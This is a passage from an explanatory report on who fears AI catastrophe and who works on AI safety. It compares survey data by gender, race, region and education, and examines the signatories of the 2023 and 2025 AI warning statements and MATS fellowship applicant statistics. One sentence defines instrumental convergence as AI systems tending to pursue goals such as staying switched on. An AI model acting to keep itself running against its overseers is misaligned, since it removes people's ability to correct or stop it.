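| Asian adults | 50 | 25 |
| Black adults | 27 | 19 |
| Hispanic adults | 25 | 17 |

The public's figures are lower partly because about four in ten people were unsure. Among experts, 50% of men and 27% of women thought designers take women's views into account well. Most experts therefore agree with Crawford and others that AI reflects some people's views better than others'. That could be true regardless of which groups fear extinction.

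### Gender, region or familiarity

Only the AI Impacts survey allows a direct comparison of how likely different groups of researchers think extinction is. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those who took theirs in Europe or North America, which is the reverse of what the critics would expect.

However, Asian-educated researchers may be only slightly more worried. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. The researchers as a whole were close to such a jump, since between 41% and 51% of them answered 10% or more, depending on the question. On the separate question about superhuman machines, the median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% for both Asian-educated and North American-educated researchers. The safest reading is that this worry is at least as common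 among researchers educated in Asia. Many of them may now work in the West. Grace and colleagues give no separate figures for Africa or Latin America.

The evidence on gender gives the critics a little support. Grace and colleagues report that women generally expected "less extreme positive or negative outcomes" than men did, but don't give the size of the difference. Men in the field therefore seem somewhat more likely to predict both very bad and very good outcomes. This fits with Pew's results if women in AI expect more ordinary harm from it but are more doubtful that it will transform the world, for better or worse.

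Grace and colleagues found that the year researchers began their PhDs and how often others had cited them had minimal influence on how good or bad they expected advanced AI to be. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% among researchers in both universities and industry.

What researchers believe about advanced AI, and how much they know about the arguments, seems to matter more. In the UCL survey, 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, so expecting powerful AI can lead to enthusiasm as well as fear.

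In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. This result is less secure than it looks, because other published comparisons of these two groups contradict each other. In one, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, which would put their median above 10%, but in another their median for that outcome was 5%.

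Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, directly measured familiarity with safety arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. He asked how well they knew ideas such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and were more likely to see AI as a tool that people can always turn off.

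Despite this unfamiliarity, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought that people generally overstate those risks.

Field's sample is small and far from random. It included some of his own professional contacts and AI safety researchers from a fellowship programme in Cambridge. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were about seven of them. They knew the safety literature best and gave extreme answers, for instance disagreeing strongly that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. In a sample this small, they could account for much of the link between familiarity and concern.

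Familiarity may just as easily be a result of worry as a cause of it, because someone who starts to worry about AI catastrophe will probably read about it and pick up the terms.

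## Who signs the warnings and who works on AI safety

Few AI researchers work on preventing a catastrophe. Critics such as Crawford and Jecker are mainly describing the people who do that work or who publicly warn about catastrophe, and their description fits this group much better than it fits members of the public who are worried. Most people in the group are men, and many belong to the effective altruism movement, which is about three-quarters white. But AI research as a whole is also mostly male, so some of the gender imbalance may have nothing to do with fear of catastrophe.

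### Effective altruists and safety researchers

The 2024 survey of effective altruists had 2,078 respondents. Of those who gave their gender, 69% were men, down from 76% in 2014, and 26% were women. Of those who gave their race or ethnicity, 75% were white and 10% Asian. The survey has no response rate because nobody knows how many effective altruists there are. People on the fringes of the movement were probably less likely to take part.

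Many effective altruists put causes other than AI risk first. *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, found that about 70% of respondents rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many said the same of global health and poverty. How involved people were in the movement predicted their priorities most strongly. Men wanted to give slightly more resources than others did to longtermist causes, which included global catastrophic risks, while being white made no substantial difference. *EA Survey* reports that in the 2022 survey, being male and being white both predicted putting such causes first.

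Pedersen and Moss don't report what share of the people who prioritise AI are men, but it is probably close to the share in the whole movement. If 73% of men and 63% of everyone else rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, men would make up 72% of those who did, compared with 69% of all respondents.

Technical researchers seem to be more heavily male. In early 2024, about 125 people working on AI alignment answered a survey posted on two online forums, and men outnumbered women almost nine to one. Anyone who saw the posts could respond, so the survey has no response rate. Only about 13 respondents would have been women, so even if the sample had been random, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 5 to 16 men per woman.

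The gender mix is more even among people entering the field. MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety, has published figures for four cohorts of applicants up to summer 2026. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* shows that women rose from 24% to 31% of applicants whose gender is known. Gender is missing for about four in ten applicants. The increase may be smaller than it looks, because women already made up about 28% of applicants in summer 2024, just before the first of these cohorts.

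The table compares these groups with the general public and with two groups from outside the safety community: published AI researchers whom University College London surveyed, and the Delphi panel of experts on many kinds of AI risk. Percentages don't add up to 100 where some people gave another answer.

| Group | People | Men (%) | Women (%) | Men per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | | 49 | 51 | 1.0 |
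| Authors of AI papers, 2024 | 4,260 | 81 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Delphi panel on AI risks, 2026 | 272 | 68 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 1,916 | 69 | 26 | 2.6 |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | | | almost 9 |
| MATS applicants, summer 2026 | 1,373 | 67 | 31 | 2.1 |
| MATS applicants who met mentors' standards, summer 2026 | 107 | 71 | 28 | 2.5 |

### How much of the imbalance is particular to safety work

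If women and men who might join the field worry about extinction equally often, as Americans do in YouGov's polls, nine men per woman means that a worried man is about nine times as likely to join as a worried woman. Part of the reason is that men are more likely to work in AI at all. The two effects multiply:

$$S = A \times k$$

Here $S$ is the number of men per woman in AI safety, $A$ is the same ratio for AI as a whole, and $k$ is any imbalance that safety work adds.

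If the baseline is people who publish AI papers, $A$ is 4.5. For the alignment researchers, $k$ is then 9/4.5, or 2, so the AI field accounts for most of the imbalance and safety work doubles the field's ratio. For the MATS applicants who met mentors' standards, $k$ is 2.5/4.5, or about 0.6, so they are less male than the field.

However, the baseline is uncertain. *A Data Story*, which compiles figures from UNESCO and other organisations, reports that 12% of AI researchers are women. That would make $A$ about 7.3 and reduce $k$ for the alignment researchers to 1.2. Among Pew's American experts, 74% were men, which would make $A$ about 2.8 and raise $k$ to 3.2. MATS applicants are also probably younger than the average researcher, and some want to work on policy, so AI researchers may not be the right comparison for them.

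On balance, AI safety looks about as male as the rest of AI, though its established technical researchers may be more male. If so, the difference could be due to how people enter the field, but it could also reflect a difference in belief. In the AI Impacts survey, women in AI expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than men did, so fewer of them may think a catastrophe is likely enough to work on preventing it.

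Senior people in AI safety are also more likely than newcomers to be men. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had about four men per woman among its fellows and about twelve men per woman among its mentors. Journalists and governments mostly consult senior people, so the people who speak publicly for the field will probably stay more male than its new recruits for some years.

The effective altruism movement is much whiter than the AI field, though the two have a similar share of men. Among Pew's American AI experts, 50% were Asian and 32% were White, while among effective altruists 10% were Asian and 75% were White. This comparison is rough, because many effective altruists live outside the United States and most don't work on AI. There is very little evidence on the race of AI safety researchers themselves. MATS collects data on race but says that the groups are small and that many answers are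 missing for one cohort.

There is even less evidence on whether these people are affluent. The published results of the 2024 effective altruism survey don't include income, but almost 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Attending a top university isn't a measure of wealth, though many of these people probably had comfortable upbringings or went on to earn good salaries.

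### The people behind the 2023 letters

Nobody appears to have published a count of signatories by gender, race or income for any of the four best-known warnings about advanced AI, so the share who are affluent white men is unknown. The published lists do give many signatories' jobs and institutions.

The first of the four was the "pause letter" of March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000 signatories, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gives more than 50,000. The lower figure may count only the signatures the institute had checked and published.

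Struckman and Kupiec, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, of whom 37 (26%) replied, and interviewed 21 of those. They approached the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly all early signatories connected with MIT, so the sample leans towards well-connected academics, though the interviewees came from five continents.

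Most of them did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe, and hardly any thought the companies would pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Many wanted to make regulators and the public pay attention, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, the power of large companies and the spread of a few designers' values around the world.

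Many of these are the critics' own worries. A count of the pause letter's signatories, if one existed, would therefore be poor evidence about who fears AI catastrophe, because it would include many people who don't. It might also miss people who do fear it but refused to sign because they disliked the idea of a pause.

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement of May 2023 is a better guide to belief, since it is only about extinction. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists company heads, AI pioneers, AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia among the signatories. Rolling Stone India reported that more than 350 people had signed the statement by the time it appeared.

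Critics objected to the signatories' power as well as their backgrounds. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan called the signatories an "AI power list" and argued that the industry leaders among them were proposing rules that would strengthen their own position. The three writers wanted more influence for groups missing from the list, many of which had warned about AI's risks to society for years but received less attention. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Whittaker and others pointed out that some prominent signatories ran companies that could have stopped developing AI. This complaint doesn't depend on the signatories' race or gender.

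### Are the 2025 lists broader?

Two statements from the autumn of 2025 drew support from a wider range of people. The first, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, is an appeal to governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Maria Ressa, a Nobel laureate who runs a news site in the Philippines, announced it at the United Nations in September. The Global Call's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) lists more than 200 people and 70 organisations at the launch, and those numbers have since passed 300 and 90.

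The 65 signatories featured on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, a former Argentine minister, an adviser to Nigeria's education minister and four leading figures in Chinese AI. Judging by their present and past posts, about 11 of the 65, or one in six, are from China, Latin America, Africa or the Philippines, whereas about six in seven people worldwide live outside the West. The rest of the list, in the call's *Individual Signatories*, includes a judge on Senegal's supreme court, the head of a digital policy group in Tanzania, a Brazilian professor of computing, a consultant at an Indian technology company and a former chairman of Indonesia's information commission. Organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal, the Gambia and Vietnam have also signed.

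Kate Crawford, whose 2016 article made the complaint about affluent white men famous, also signed the call. The call covers disinformation, mass unemployment and human rights violations as well as engineered pandemics and loss of control, so her signature doesn't show that she now fears extinction. For the same reason, a Nigerian or Colombian signature on this list is weaker evidence of fear of catastrophe than a signature on the extinction statement. But the list does show that some critics and some people who warn of catastrophe will support the same demands if the text includes the concerns of both.

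The other statement came from the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. The supporting text mentions extinction, along with job losses and threats to freedom. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; two evangelical leaders; an adviser to the Pope; the musician will.i.am; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* adds two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin.

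Many people who are not famous have also signed this statement. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures in the statement's first weeks. An undated copy of the *Statement on Superintelligence* shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and another of the institute's pages, from March 2026 or later, shows 134,015. If all of these figures are right, the total has roughly doubled since the launch. The totals don't show whether the new signatories are women, poor or from Africa.

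Chinese scientists had joined such warnings before 2025. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed statements from meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice. The later lists are broader, but critics who called the earlier ones purely Western overlooked their Chinese signatories.

The people who signed the 2025 statements vary more in politics, religion and nationality than in social class. They include former presidents, Nobel laureates and a duke, who are about as privileged as the executives who signed in 2023. The red lines call invites signatures only from people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", so it can't represent ordinary people who worry about AI in any country.

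### The people who warned about other harms

Many well-known critics of the focus on extinction are women of colour. In the article where Chowdhury described "Doomers", Rolling Stone profiled five women who had warned about AI before the 2023 letters. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis software misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.8% for white men. Safiya Noble studied racism in search results, and Seeta Peña Gangadharan worried that automated systems would shut poor people out of housing and benefits.

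The article deliberately profiled women whom the industry had ignored, so the striking contrast between them and the men who signed the extinction statement doesn't show what share of all critics are women or people of colour. There seems to be no published count. The UCL survey does give some reason to expect more women among people who study AI's present harms, since women in AI were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry.

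The comparison also shows that AI's gender and racial imbalances affect people on both sides. Gebru recalls seeing four or five Black people among five to seven thousand attendees at AI conferences early in her career. If her memory is about right, at most one in a thousand attendees was Black, so very few Black people could have signed any warning that circulated there.

### From equal worry to unequal voice

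The best-documented reason fewer women than men work on AI catastrophe is that fewer have technical training. Women hold about a third of jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, according to Women in AI Ethics, a group that promotes women's work in that field. They make up an even smaller share of AI researchers, so few women could move into technical safety work, whatever their views on extinction risk.

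The interests of MATS applicants fit this explanation. Among 719 applicants from 2024 who gave their gender, men were more interested in working out what happens inside AI models, and women in AI governance. Men hold about 80% of jobs in software engineering and physics, while women are about 60% of people in the humanities. A woman with a history degree who worries about AI can work on policy, but usually not on the inner workings of a neural network.

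Women also use AI less than men, although the gap may be closing. Carnegie Endowment (2025) cites a Deloitte estimate that women's use of generative AI tripled in a year while men's rose 2.2-fold, but its own California survey suggests that the gap is lasting longer than Deloitte expected. People who rarely use a technology seem less likely to choose a career in it, but nobody has shown that this affects who joins AI safety.

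MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that at most 2% of applicants in any cohort had not been to college. It also reports that applicants with only a bachelor's degree have become more common, but its table shows their share falling from 44% to 35%. People without a degree are almost absent from the applicant pool, although in April 2026 they were slightly more likely than graduates to tell YouGov they were very concerned about extinction. This is the widest gap between the worried public and the people who work on the problem.

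Places are also scarce, with 2,210 applicants for about 120 in summer 2026, and taking part can be hard to afford. MATS paid fellows $4,800 a month in summer 2023, and only 30% of those it later surveyed would have taken part without pay. Without the stipend, a larger share of fellows would probably have had savings or rich parents. Even with it, people supporting a family may be unable to leave a steady job for a short fellowship. There seem to be no published figures on how grants for AI safety work are divided by gender, race or family background.

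Fellows at MATS spend 12 weeks at its offices in Berkeley or London. London and the San Francisco Bay Area are also the main centres of effective altruism. A researcher in Lagos would need a visa and three months away from home, while one in Oakland could commute. These demands must limit who applies, but the size of the effect is unknown because MATS's published figures on its applicants don't include their countries.

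Personal networks affect who works on AI safety and who signs the warnings. Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before it published the pause letter. The letter's first signatures therefore came from a mostly male field. Connections also help people build careers. Former MATS fellows rated their mentors and the other participants as the most valuable parts of the programme. Effective altruists recruit heavily at leading universities, which may be one reason so many of them studied there.

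Journalists then choose whom to quote. In May 2023, Hinton's warning was on the front page of the New York Times, while Gebru and others had warned about AI for years with less effect. Struckman and Kupiec describe something similar with the pause letter, where only a few signatories, such as Elon Musk and Max Tegmark, became known to the public. A reader could easily have concluded that the letter came from a few famous men, although the signatories they interviewed included a professor in Johannesburg.

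These examples don't show how much gender or race influenced the coverage. A pioneer who leaves Google to warn about his own invention would be news regardless of his gender or race. The press also widely reported Google's dismissal of Gebru, and Buolamwini discussed AI's dangers with President Biden in the summer of 2023. A fair test would compare how often newspapers quote men and women of similar seniority who give similar warnings, but there seems to be no such study.

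### Attempts to widen participation

Since 2025, campaigners have looked for supporters outside the technology industry. The organisers of the red lines call say it reaches beyond AI scientists to leaders in economics, human rights and diplomacy. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute helped launch a declaration of "pro-human" principles for AI with conservative, progressive and civil society groups. Local safety groups in countries such as Vietnam and Turkey have signed the red lines call, and these groups may eventually help people there enter the field without going through California.

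For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS replaced separate reviews by each group of mentors with a more centralized process that hid some of the applicants' details from reviewers. In the three cohorts before the change, 8.4% of women and 8.1% of men met the mentors' standards. In the first cohort after it, 7.0% of women and 8.3% of men did. Women's rate fell by about 1.6 points relative to men's, which is well within the margin of error of about 4 points, so there is no good evidence that the change helped or hurt women.

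Blind review may not have had much to correct. Over all four cohorts, 7.8% of the 989 women and 8.2% of the 2,376 men met the standards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Women were only 29% of the applicants whose gender is known, so most of the imbalance arose before anyone read an application. The number of women applying has more than tripled since the winter of 2024–25, while the number of men has grown about two and a half times. If that continues, recruitment will change the field's make-up more than blind review could.
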